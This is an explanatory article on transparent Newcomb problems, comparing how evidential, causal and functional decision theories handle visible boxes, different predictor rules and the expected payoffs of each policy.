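# Transparent Newcomb problems: choosing after you have seen what the predictor did

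## Newcomb's problem, the version with visible boxes, and the theories that disagree about it

A transparent Newcomb problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing certain evidence, and acts on that forecast. The agent sees the evidence, which reveals what the predictor did, and then chooses. The puzzle is a variant of the original Newcomb's problem, in which the agent has to choose without knowing what the predictor did. Philosophers have argued about the original since 1969, and causal decision theory, one of the main theories of rational choice, grew out of that argument.

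### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take Box B alone (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the million in Box B if and only if it foresaw one-boxing. The predictor has since left, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change. The agent knows all of this and that the predictor is very reliable. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts the predictor's accuracy at 99%.

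| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two familiar principles of choice give opposite answers here. By the principle of dominance, an agent should take an option that does better than its rival in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing is such an option, since it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. By the principle of maximising expected utility, an agent should average the possible payoffs of each option, weight each payoff by its probability, and take the option with the higher average. If the weights are the probabilities of a full and an empty box given each choice, one-boxing wins easily. A one-boxer has a 99% chance of a full box, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A two-boxer has a 1% chance of a full box and a 99% chance of an empty one, which is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99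 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure at one point, a slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000.)

If the predictor is right with probability *a* whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has the higher average payoff whenever *a* exceeds 0.5005, so the result holds even for a predictor barely better than a coin toss.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) reasons in this second way and one-boxes. It asks which act would be the best news, and learning that it had left the $1,000 behind would be strong evidence that Box B is full. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) asks what its act would cause, and its act cannot change what is inside a sealed box. Let *p* be its probability that Box B is full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is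 $1,000 more whatever *p* is. At *p* = 0.5, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000. So the causal agent two-boxes. A predictor who can follow this reasoning will nearly always have left Box B empty, so causal agents typically go home with $1,000. Causal theorists accept this, and many reply that the problem rewards an irrational choice.

The two calculations use different meanings of the phrase "the probability that the box is full if I one-box", a difference the philosopher Robert Stalnaker pointed out in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. One meaning is the probability of a full box given that the agent one-boxes, which is 0.99. The other is the probability of the conditional statement "if I were to one-box, the box would be full". Taking the box does not cause anyone to fill it, so this probability is just *p*, the same as for two-boxing. Gibbard and Harper (1976) built this distinction into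 a general theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their terms, an act's "value" measures how welcome it is as news, and its "utility" measures how well it serves the agent's goals. Gibbard and Harper held that a rational agent maximises utility.

The usual view is that EDT leads to one-boxing, but Ellery Eells argued that an evidential agent who knows its own beliefs and desires will take both boxes for the extra thousand. He held that the prediction and the choice both come from those beliefs and desires, so the choice gives such an agent no further evidence about what is in Box B. Critics answer that many agents lack this self-knowledge, and that a theory of rational choice has to cover them too.

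The public also split. Martin Gardner presented the problem to readers of *Scientific American* in July 1973, and Nozick agreed to go through their letters. In Gardner's follow-up column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick counted 89 of the first 148 letters in favor of taking one box and 37 in favor of taking both.

### Making Box B visible

Gibbard and Harper's article circulated as a working paper in January 1976 and appeared in print in 1978. It also contains an early form of the transparent problem, and Greene (2018) quotes it in *Success-First Decision Theories*. The subject first takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the thousand dollars in the second box as well. The decision is the same as if the opaque box had been transparent, because the subject already knows whether the million is there.

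Yudkowsky and Soares credit the version with two see-through boxes to Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006. This version adds a precise rule for the predictor, which puts the million in Box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave Box A behind on seeing both boxes full. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) described one way to make this prediction, which is to simulate the agent seeing a million dollars in the larger box. The real agent finds the million there if the simulated agent takes only that box, and finds the box empty if the simulated agent takes both.

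When the boxes are visible, the agent's choice may depend on what it sees, so the simulation has to assume something about what the box contains. In the original problem, as Drescher remarks, the opaque box hides the simulation's result from the agent, so the simulation does not have to predict its own result. Predictors could follow other rules with visible boxes, and some of those rules change the right answer, but Drescher's "full-box rule" is standard.

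Suppose the agent sees the million in Box B. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking Box B alone pays $1,000,000. The causal agent takes both, as before, and the evidential agent now does too. When Box B was closed, taking it alone was evidence that it held the million, but once the agent can see the contents, the choice gives no further evidence about them. Eells had to assume self-knowledge to break the evidential link between the choice and the contents, but here seeing the contents is enough to break it.

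Evidential theorists had long argued against causal theorists by pointing out that causal agents end up poor in Newcomb's problem. Greene observes that in a world of transparent Newcomb problems, causal and evidential agents both tend to end up poor, because a predictor who foresees that they would take both boxes leaves Box B empty. A follower of a third theory could therefore make the same argument against both. Yudkowsky and Soares do so in support of their own theory, functional decision theory (FDT), arguing that agents who follow it leave the thousand behind and do better than evidential and causal agents. They also argue that the transparent problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she foresees that the traveller will pay her once they reach town.

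In a "transparent Newcomb problem", the word "transparent" describes the boxes. Greene notes that John Broome, David Gauthier and Derek Parfit apply it to the agent instead, meaning that others can predict what the agent will do. In that sense, the agent in the original Newcomb problem is already transparent, even though Box B is opaque.

### Observations, policies, updating and intervention

An *observation* is what the agent learns during the problem before it chooses. The original problem has no useful observation, since everyone sees the same closed box. The transparent version has two possible observations, "full" and "empty".

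A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each observation, such as "one-box if full, two-box if empty". With two observations and two actions, there are four possible policies. An agent has a policy even though it sees only one of the two observations, because there is still a fact about what it would have done on seeing the other. Drescher's predictor acts only on the part of the policy that covers a full box.

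*Updating* means replacing one's earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a coin of unknown bias to distinguish evidence from causal influence, and adding numbers to the example shows how updating works. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Before any toss, the probability that it will land heads is 0.75. If it lands heads, the two-headed hypothesis becomes more likely, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 0.83. The first toss provides evidence about the coin but doesn't influence the second toss.

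An agent is *updateful* if it evaluates its options with probabilities it has revised in this way. It is *updateless* if it evaluates whole policies with the probabilities it had before the observation. An updateless agent can still use the observation to find out which part of its policy applies, but it does not use it to work out which policy is best.

An *intervention* sets a variable in a model directly and changes only what depends on it. If someone places the coin heads up instead of tossing it, the probability of heads on the next toss stays at 0.75, because the coin's position is then no evidence of bias. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x. His models include a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and the do operation recomputes only the variables that can be reached from X by following the arrows.

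### Evidential and causal decision theory as formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares can use these terms to state the theories so that the differences are easy to see. Let V be the payoff, with dollars standing in for utility, and let E[V | …] be the expected payoff given whatever follows the bar. Let *x* be the observation and *a* an action.

An evidential agent chooses the action that would be the best news, given everything it has observed:

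EDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | Obs = *x*, Act = *a*]

The action is treated here as evidence, just as the observation is. In the original Newcomb problem, where there is no *x*, the probability of a full box is 0.99 conditional on Act = one-box and 0.01 conditional on Act = two-box.

A causal agent chooses the action with the best causal effects, given everything it has observed:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]

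The agent still conditions on the observation, but now it intervenes on the action. No arrow runs from the action to Box B, so the probability that the box is full is the same *p* under both interventions. Other versions of causal decision theory agree with this one in Newcomb's problem. Lewis, for example, averaged over hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its acts.

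### Logical dependence and functional decision theory

The third theory relies on a further relation between events, *logical dependence*, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be almost sure that the other shows 7336 too. No signal has passed between the calculators, and their designs may be completely different, but the displays agree because both reflect the result of the same computation. A fault in one calculator can make the displays disagree, and a less reliable calculator weakens the dependence without eliminating it.

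Two things can match without being related in this way. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, making the Paris one green would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Ordinary causation is a special case of the relation. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the calculator there displays, the note depends on the result of the sum, and it also depends causally on the calculator.

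An agent and a predictor with an accurate model of it are roughly like two calculators doing the same sum. The predictor works out in advance what the agent will decide to do. Drescher makes a similar comparison with people, who can usually predict someone else's answer to a sum by doing the sum themselves.

A functional agent therefore treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure. It chooses the output that has the best results wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure:

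FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)]

P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of what depends on what, which now includes logical as well as causal dependence. FDT(P, G, *x*) is the output of the agent's procedure when its inputs are P, G and the observation *x*. In the original problem, setting this output to one-boxing changes both the act and the prediction. The probability of a full box becomes 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. The functional agent therefore one-boxes, with the same figures as the evidential agent.

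FDT does not always agree with EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and causes fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, while avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision, and changing the output of the agent's decision procedure would not change whether it has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is muddled, since it requires agents who are unsure of their own desires, and they would like philosophers to stop using it. It still shows that FDT ignores some correlations between acts and the world, while EDT takes them all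 into account.

FDT has a serious gap of its own. If a decision procedure outputs one-boxing on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To consider two-boxing, the agent has to ask what would be true if a mathematical fact were different, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to answer such questions. FDT's formula works once someone supplies the graph G, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no method for finding the logical dependencies that belong in it, and they describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

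### Two ways to leave the thousand

Yudkowsky and Soares point out two differences between the formulas for CDT and FDT. The causal agent intervenes on its physical act, while the functional agent intervenes on the output of its procedure, so the prediction can depend on its choice. The second difference is in how the formulas use the observation. The causal agent conditions on Obs = *x*, so once it has seen a full box it considers only situations in which the box is full. The FDT formula has no such condition. The observation appears only inside FDT(P, G, *x*), where it determines which output the agent is choosing. A functional agent who sees the million can therefore still give weight to the possibility of an empty box when it compares its options. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer a version in which the agent compares whole policies, though they say this makes no difference to the problems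 in their paper.

Functional agents one-box in the transparent problem, but this does not settle which of the two differences is responsible. The agent may have to set its observation aside and judge its policy as it would have before looking. It would then leave the thousand because agents with that policy usually find the million. Or it may be enough for the agent to treat the prediction as dependent on its own decision procedure, while fully accepting that the box in front of it is full. Drescher seems to argue in this second way. He grants that the million is there, that he sees it and that it cannot change, but holds that if he were to take both boxes, contrary to fact, the million would not have been there. An agent who reasons this way does not forget or discount anything it saw, but it does have to make sense of a supposition that contradicts what it sees.

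## What exactly the predictor predicts

Drescher claims that if he were to take both boxes, the million would not have been there. This claim depends on his predictor's rule, which is to fill Box B according to what Drescher would do if he saw it full. Another predictor might fill it according to what he would do if he saw it empty, and then taking both boxes when he sees the million would have no bearing on whether it was there. Since an agent may respond differently to a full box and an empty one, a statement of the problem has to specify which response the predictor predicts.

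### Four policies and four rules

The agent's four possible policies are:

- One-box always.
- One-box if full, two-box if empty. This agent reciprocates, taking the thousand only if the predictor has withheld the million.
- Two-box if full, one-box if empty. This agent is defiant. It works out from the contents what the predictor expected and does the opposite.
- Two-box always.

The list leaves out agents who choose at random. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) handles these by treating the coin or dice as another thing the agent observes before choosing, so the policy still gives a definite action for every combination of observations.

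The predictor, for its part, could follow any of these rules:

- The full-box rule: fill Box B if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full.
- The empty-box rule: fill it if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it empty.
- The whatever-is-seen rule: fill it if and only if the agent would one-box on either sight.
- The unconditional rule: fill it if and only if the agent will in fact one-box.

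The unconditional rule seems like the obvious way to adapt the original problem to visible boxes, and MacDermott and colleagues cite papers by Frank Arntzenius and David Gauthier that use it. But it is the only rule on the list that doesn't account for what the agent sees, so the predictor cannot follow it with some agents.

### Forecasts that cannot come true, and forecasts that cannot fail

Under the unconditional rule, the predictor either forecasts one-boxing and fills the box, or forecasts two-boxing and leaves it empty. Whether the forecast is right depends on what the agent does after seeing whether the box is full.

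| Policy | Forecast "one-box", box full | Forecast "two-box", box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box always | right | wrong |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | right | right |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | wrong | wrong |
| Two-box always | wrong | right |

For the two agents who always do the same thing, exactly one forecast is right, and a good predictor will make it. The defiant agent makes either forecast wrong. If it sees the million, it takes both boxes, and if it sees that Box B is empty, it takes only Box B and leaves with nothing. Behaving this way costs the agent money, but the problem doesn't rule it out. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses this agent to show that no predictor can follow the unconditional rule for every possible agent. Even a predictor that knew everything about the agent, including its defiance, would fail,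 because it would still have to fill Box B or leave it empty and then let the agent look before choosing.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the trouble remains even if one drops causation and describes the predictor by its track record, so it does not come from supposing that the agent's choice causes the earlier prediction. Suppose that 99% of one-boxing choices come with a full box and 99% of two-boxing choices come with an empty one. A defiant agent one-boxes only when it sees an empty box and two-boxes only when it sees a full one, so both percentages are zero for this agent.

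The reciprocating agent causes a milder problem. Either forecast about this agent would come true, so knowing that the predictor is never wrong doesn't tell us whether it will fill the box. If it fills the box with probability *r*, the agent's expected payoff is *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,000, which can be anything from $1,000 to $1,000,000.

### Barring the awkward agents

One repair is to keep the unconditional rule and restrict who may play. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) admits only agents whose dispositions allow a correct prediction, which excludes those who would defy either prediction. For agents who would make either prediction come true, Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty.

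Meacham does the same for a betting problem that he takes from Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. Meacham excludes agents who would back the Red Sox on hearing "you will win" and the Yankees on hearing "you will lose". If the Yankees are going to win a game, such an agent would lose after hearing "you will win", because it would back the Red Sox, and win after hearing "you will lose", because it would back the Yankees. So in about nine games out of ten, neither announcement would be true. In the remaining games, either one would be.

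The restriction does no harm to Meacham's own argument, which compares evidential and causal agents, because both take two boxes whatever they see and so both may play. It is less satisfactory as a general definition of the problem. The predictor's stinginess is a substantive assumption, because it makes the reciprocating policy worth $1,000 when a generous predictor would have made it worth $1,000,000. Together with the bar, it means that only agents who always one-box find the million. The whatever-is-seen rule has the same result, except that it lets defiant agents play, and they will usually find an empty box. A generous predictor, which filled the box whenever it could do so without being wrong, would match the full-box rule instead, so choosing how to break the tie is in effect choosing between these two rules.

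To know which agents to bar, someone also has to know how each would respond to a full box and to an empty one. But a predictor with that knowledge doesn't need the unconditional rule.

### Predicting the policy instead of the act

The other repair is to specify which observation the prediction is about. Drescher's predictor simulates the agent in front of a full box, and Yudkowsky and Soares, and MacDermott and colleagues, use the same rule. A defiant agent is then no harder to predict than any other. It would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the predictor leaves Box B empty. The agent then takes only the empty box, but the prediction is still correct because it was about a full box. The rule also settles what the predictor should do with the reciprocating agent. That agent would one-box if it saw the million, so the predictor should fill the box. Leaving it empty is a mistake,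 even though the agent then two-boxes.

MacDermott and colleagues generalise this into a principle for stating such problems: an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's *decision rule* and not on its decision. The decision is the act the agent ends up performing, and the decision rule, in a problem with one choice, is the agent's policy. The dependence may be causal, logical or merely evidential, since the principle is neutral between decision theories. A prediction of how the agent would respond to one stated observation, such as a full box, satisfies the principle because that response is part of the decision rule.

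Their graphs show why. In a *mechanised* causal graph, every ordinary variable has a mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its inputs. The decision's mechanism is the decision rule. In the transparent problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the decision, and a path runs from the decision rule through the predictor's mechanism to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees what the predictor did. The prediction and the decision determine the payoff. These arrows never form a loop.

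Now suppose that the predictor forecasts the decision itself. The graph then needs an arrow from the decision to the prediction, and it still needs one from the prediction to the decision because the agent sees what the predictor did. These two arrows form a cycle. Graphs of this kind may not contain cycles, so that one can choose any probabilities for each variable given its inputs, multiply them, and always get consistent probabilities for the whole situation. For a defiant agent and a 99% accurate predictor under the full-box rule, this gives a 1% chance of a full box and two-boxing, and a 99% chance of an empty box and one-boxing. With a cycle, the probabilities chosen for each variable may contradict each other, as they do for the same agent under the unconditional rule.

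Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the cycle in a similar way. Their graph for the functional agent has one node for what its procedure outputs on seeing a full box and another for what it outputs on seeing an empty one. The prediction depends on the full-box node and determines which node controls the act.

The principle guarantees that a problem is consistent but allows many different rules for the predictor. Each rule is a list of the policies for which the predictor will fill the box, so with four policies there are sixteen possible rules. Under one of these rules, the predictor fills the box only for agents who would always two-box, and at 99% accuracy those agents would average $991,000. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* also considers how the predictor might run its simulations. The predictor could simulate each state of the box once, or simulate one state and then the other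 only if the agent's response does not fit the first. It could also simulate both states many times to detect agents who randomise, but it would then need another rule for agents who one-box most but not all of the time.

### What each policy earns

Suppose that, for every agent, the predictor is right 99% of the time about whatever its rule requires it to forecast. For example, it might know the agent's policy perfectly, follow its rule in 99 cases out of 100 and do the opposite in the other case. The expected payoffs under the three well-defined rules are then as follows.

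| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Whatever-is-seen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box always | $990,000 | $990,000 | **$990,000** |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | **$990,010** | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $10,010 | **$990,990** | $10,010 |
| Two-box always | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Each figure is an average over everyone who enters with that policy, including those the predictor gets wrong. Under the full-box rule, an agent with the reciprocating policy finds the box full with probability 0.99 and leaves with $1,000,000, or finds it empty with probability 0.01 and leaves with $1,000. The average is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent who always two-boxes gets $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor is wrong and $1,000 otherwise, for an average of $10,010 + $990 = $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues give the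 same two totals, although their working for the second uses $1,000,000 where it should use $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares cover the full-box column with two expressions, where *q* is the probability that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box. One-boxing on a full box is worth $990,000 + *q* × $10, and two-boxing on a full box is worth $10,010 + *q* × $990. (Their paper misprints the $10,010 as "$110,00".) Setting *q* to 0 or 1 gives the four entries. Under this rule, the response to an empty box changes the value by only $10 or $990, while the response to a full box changes it by at least $979,000.

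Under the empty-box rule, the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing Box B empty. The best policy is now the defiant one, which could not exist alongside a reliable predictor under the unconditional rule. A defiant agent would leave the thousand behind if it saw Box B empty, so the predictor usually fills the box, and the agent then takes both the million and the thousand. This policy earns $990 more on average than always one-boxing, but in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, the agent has to leave a visible $1,000 behind and gets nothing.

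To qualify for the million under the whatever-is-seen rule, the agent must be willing to leave the thousand behind both when it sees the million and when it sees an empty box. Always one-boxing is therefore the best policy. The 99% accuracy here applies to a single forecast of whether the agent would one-box in both cases. If the predictor instead made a separate forecast for each case, each independently right 99% of the time, both would be right 98.01% of the time. Always one-boxing would then earn $980,100 on average and would still be the best policy by a wide margin.

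Each rule has a different best policy, but the two policies that make the same choice whether the box is full or empty each earn the same amount under all three rules. So even people who agree to judge policies by their average payoff can't say what one should do on seeing a million dollars in a transparent box unless they know the rule. Leaving the thousand behind is the right choice under the full-box rule and the whatever-is-seen rule. Under the empty-box rule, an agent who does so forgoes $1,000 every time it finds the million.

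The full-box result also holds for predictors much less accurate than 99%. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, the reciprocating policy earns $1,000 + *a* × $999,000, and always two-boxing earns $1,000 + (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000. The reciprocating policy earns more whenever *a* exceeds about 0.50025.

### How a predictor's record can mislead

The predictor can make two kinds of mistake. It can fill the box for someone who then takes both boxes, which everyone can see. It can also leave the box empty for someone who would have one-boxed on seeing it full, which nobody can check because that person never sees a full box. A single accuracy figure therefore depends on an assumption about how often the second mistake happens.

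In Arbital's version, the predictor's success rate reflects the fact that everyone who has so far seen a full Box B has taken it alone. Some people who found the box empty have been indignant, but given the predictor's record in the cases that can be tested, they are probably wrong about what they would have done had it been full. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that a predictor who is reliable about people who see a full box is also reliable about people who see an empty one. A predictor who fills the box only when nearly certain could have a perfect record and still leave it empty for many people who would have taken only Box B.

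The payoffs are not very sensitive to this. Suppose the predictor never fills the box for someone who would take both, but fills it for only 70% of those who would one-box. Every full box would then count as a success. The reciprocating policy would earn 0.7 × $1,000,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $700,300, while always two-boxing would earn $1,000. In general, under the full-box rule, the reciprocating policy earns more than always two-boxing if people who would one-box on seeing a full box are more than about 1.001 times as likely to get one as people who would not. The comparison depends on how differently the predictor treats the two groups, and a record of full boxes alone shows only part of that difference.

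### Why the predictor has to be fallible

Arbital's predictor has either been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. The entry includes such a limit because a perfect predictor would introduce a separate, distracting difficulty. If the predictor cannot err, under the full-box rule nobody ever sees a full box and takes both, so an agent who sees the million and wonders whether to take the thousand as well is considering something the set-up rules out.

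An evidential agent cannot calculate the expected payoff of two-boxing on a full box if the predictor is perfect. The probability of one thing given another is the probability of both divided by the probability of the second, so it is undefined when the second has probability zero. Suppose the agent gives itself a 50% chance of two-boxing on a full box. With a 99% accurate predictor, the probability that the box is full and the agent takes both is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Because this is above zero, the agent can condition on that event, and the expected payoff of two-boxing given a full box is $1,001,000. With a perfect predictor, the probability is 0.5 × 0 = 0, so the expected payoff is undefined.

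Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention that an evidential agent ignores any action with probability zero. Under this convention, an evidential agent who sees the million put there by a perfect predictor one-boxes, because one-boxing is the only option left. If the predictor were 99.99% accurate, the same agent would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. Because such a small change in accuracy reverses the verdict, the verdict is a product of the convention and is little evidence of whether leaving the extra $1,000 is a good choice.

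A causal agent can still evaluate two-boxing because it intervenes on its act instead of conditioning on it, although it has to imagine an infallible predictor making a mistake. If the agent is certain that it would take both boxes, it runs into trouble earlier, because it gives a full box probability zero and cannot update on seeing one. With a 99% accurate predictor, such an agent expects a full box 1% of the time, so it can update when it sees one.

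Some writers accept that the predictor is perfect and change the question. In the comments on *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, one reader objects that if a perfect predictor has foreseen one-boxing, the agent has no choice left to make. The author replies that the question is whether the agent made the best choice, not which choice it should make. Another reader points out that a perfect predictor can still simulate a two-boxer, show the simulation a full box and watch it take both. The full-box rule therefore remains well defined for a perfect predictor, because the predictor can find out how an agent would respond to a full box that the agent will never actually see. But this does not help an agent who is looking at a real full box and needs a probability for what follows if it takes both.

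### A visible prediction gives information away

When the boxes are transparent, the agent learns the prediction before it chooses, and a defiant agent uses this knowledge only to do the opposite. Arbital describes a more profitable use, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. To forecast a choice, the predictor has to forecast everything the choice depends on, so the agent can make its choice depend on something it wants to know.

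Suppose the agent has until the end of the day to choose. It resolves that if Box B is full, it will one-box if and only if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, rises that day. If the agent sees a full box, the predictor must have foreseen one-boxing, and therefore a rise. The agent borrows money and buys short-term call options, which pay off when prices go up. When trading closes, it checks the index and carries out its resolution. The resolution has to be sincere, because a full box is evidence of a rise only if the agent's choice really will follow the market.

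The scheme is worthwhile only if the agent bets enough to make up for what it loses on the boxes. Suppose the index rises on half of all days, the predictor is 99% accurate even about this agent, and the agent two-boxes whenever Box B is empty. A full box then means a 99% chance of a rise. Without the options, the agent averages $500,505 from the boxes, because it qualifies for the million only on rising days. That is $489,505 less than the $990,010 it would average with the reciprocating policy. A bet at even odds on a 99% chance gains an average of 98 cents per dollar staked, and the agent can place it only when the box is full, which is half of all days. It therefore needs to stake about $1 million each time to break even with the reciprocating policy, and a larger stake puts it ahead on average. Options can pay much better than even odds, so a far smaller stake could be enough.

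If the agent finds the box empty, it could also buy put options, which pay off when prices fall. If this worked equally well, it would halve the necessary stake. But an empty box is evidence about what the agent would have done at the end of the day if the box had been full, and in that case it would have been buying calls. The inference to the actual market holds only if the agent's own trades do not move the index and the agent would have made the same resolution whichever box it saw.

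## How evidential and causal agents choose after they see the boxes

After seeing the boxes, evidential and causal agents revise their probabilities and choose by comparing the two acts still available, not the average payoffs of whole policies. The discussion below assumes a predictor who follows the full-box rule with 99% accuracy.

### What a full box does to the evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that once an agent sees that Box B is full, the evidential and causal formulas both give two-boxing a value of $1,001,000 and one-boxing a value of $1,000,000. Evidential and causal agents therefore take both boxes. They also take both if Box B is empty, because two-boxing then yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing.

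The causal agent reasons as it did when Box B was closed. The evidential agent changes its verdict, and a table of probabilities shows why. Suppose that, before looking, the evidential agent thinks it equally likely that it would one-box or two-box if it saw a full box.

| | Would one-box on a full box | Would two-box on a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Box B is full | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Box B is empty | 0.005 | 0.495 |

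While Box B is closed, the agent compares the two columns. The box is full in 99% of the left column and 1% of the right, so leaving the thousand is strong evidence that the box is full. Seeing the million rules out the bottom row, where the box is empty. The agent is still far more likely to be in the left column than the right, but the probability of a full box is now 1 in both, so its act cannot raise it. In the usual phrase, the observation *screens off* the act from the contents.

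Taking both boxes is still evidence that the predictor made a mistake, which puts the agent in the cell whose probability is 0.005. In Arbital's version, the agent imagines concluding that the predictor has erred for the first time, rather than that its own eyes have deceived it. The predictor's record is worth no money to the agent, so this news doesn't count against taking both.

MacDermott and colleagues describe the same change with their graphs. In the original problem, an evidential agent can reason from its act back to its decision rule, and from there forward to the prediction and the payoff. In the transparent problem, the agent already knows the prediction, and knowing it blocks that path. Only the direct arrow from act to payoff is left, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

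An agent can sometimes infer what is in the opaque box without seeing inside it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) discusses a game-show story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. Neal points out that she can therefore infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, so her problem is in effect the transparent one. In *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, Pruss (2025) argues that an agent who knows that it has a one-boxer's character can likewise infer that the million is there, and should then take both boxes. If that knowledge makes a full box 99% likely whatever the agent now does, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000.

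An evidential agent leaves the thousand when it hasn't looked in the boxes, yet would take it whatever it saw there. Neal reports an exchange about whether these choices are consistent, using a version where a gene explains the predictor's success and a test can reveal which variant the agent has. John Pollock held that anyone who would take both boxes after either test result should take both without the test. Arif Ahmed replied that the agent faces a different problem once it learns the result, because its acts are then no longer evidence of what is in the box. An evidential theorist can therefore consistently recommend different choices before and after the test.

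Either way, a predictor can easily foresee what evidential and causal agents will choose. They therefore find Box B empty about 99% of the time and earn $11,000 on average, the expected payoff of always two-boxing.

### Agents who are certain of themselves

If the predictor is perfect, an evidential agent cannot evaluate taking both boxes when it sees a full box, because it assigns that combination probability zero. The same problem arises with a fallible predictor if the agent is certain of its own choice.

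Let *s* be the probability the agent assigns to taking both boxes if it sees a full box. Before it looks, it gives probability 0.01 × *s* to seeing a full box and taking both. If *s* is one in a million, that probability is one in a hundred million, but the agent can still condition on the event. The payoff in that case is $1,001,000, so it takes both. If *s* is exactly 0, the event has probability zero and the agent can't condition on it, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's convention it one-boxes.

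They attach this proviso to their claim that evidential agents take both boxes, and credit Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that extreme beliefs about itself can make an evidential agent do anything. Such beliefs are also self-confirming. An evidential agent certain that it would leave the thousand does leave it, and if it takes both boxes when Box B is empty, it averages $990,010. An evidential agent certain that it would take both boxes whatever it saw does so, and averages $11,000. The two agents have the same theory and the same desires, and both have accurate beliefs about themselves.

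This is a poor defence of evidential one-boxing, because somebody else would have to work out the best act and then instil the belief in the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares, following James Joyce, argue that a theory that depends on such help can't be the correct account of rational choice.

One can also exclude the case by definition. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) requires an agent's model of the world to give every available action a nonzero probability after every history the model allows. This applies even if the agent in fact follows a fixed policy.

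An evidential agent's choice can depend on what it thinks would cause it to depart from its usual choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a choice between $1 and $100 in which a cosmic ray very occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done, and anyone hit by a ray needs a hospital check-up costing $1,000. An evidential agent who nearly always takes the $1 must regard taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it, so it takes the $1.

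The same could happen in front of a full box. Suppose the agent is almost sure that it would leave the thousand, and believes that only a ray could make it take both. Taking both is then worth $1,001,000 minus the cost of the check-up. If the check-up costs $1,000, the two acts tie, and if it costs $2,000, taking both is worth only $999,000, so the agent leaves the thousand. Giving a tiny probability to taking both therefore restores the usual verdict only if taking both carries no other bad news.

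None of this affects a causal agent, which takes both boxes. It treats its act as an intervention, so the act gives it no reason to believe in a cosmic ray, and what it expects to do doesn't change how the two acts compare.

### When the agent might be misreading the box

So far, we have assumed that the agent sees the boxes' contents accurately. If it can misread them, its choice is again evidence about what the boxes contain.

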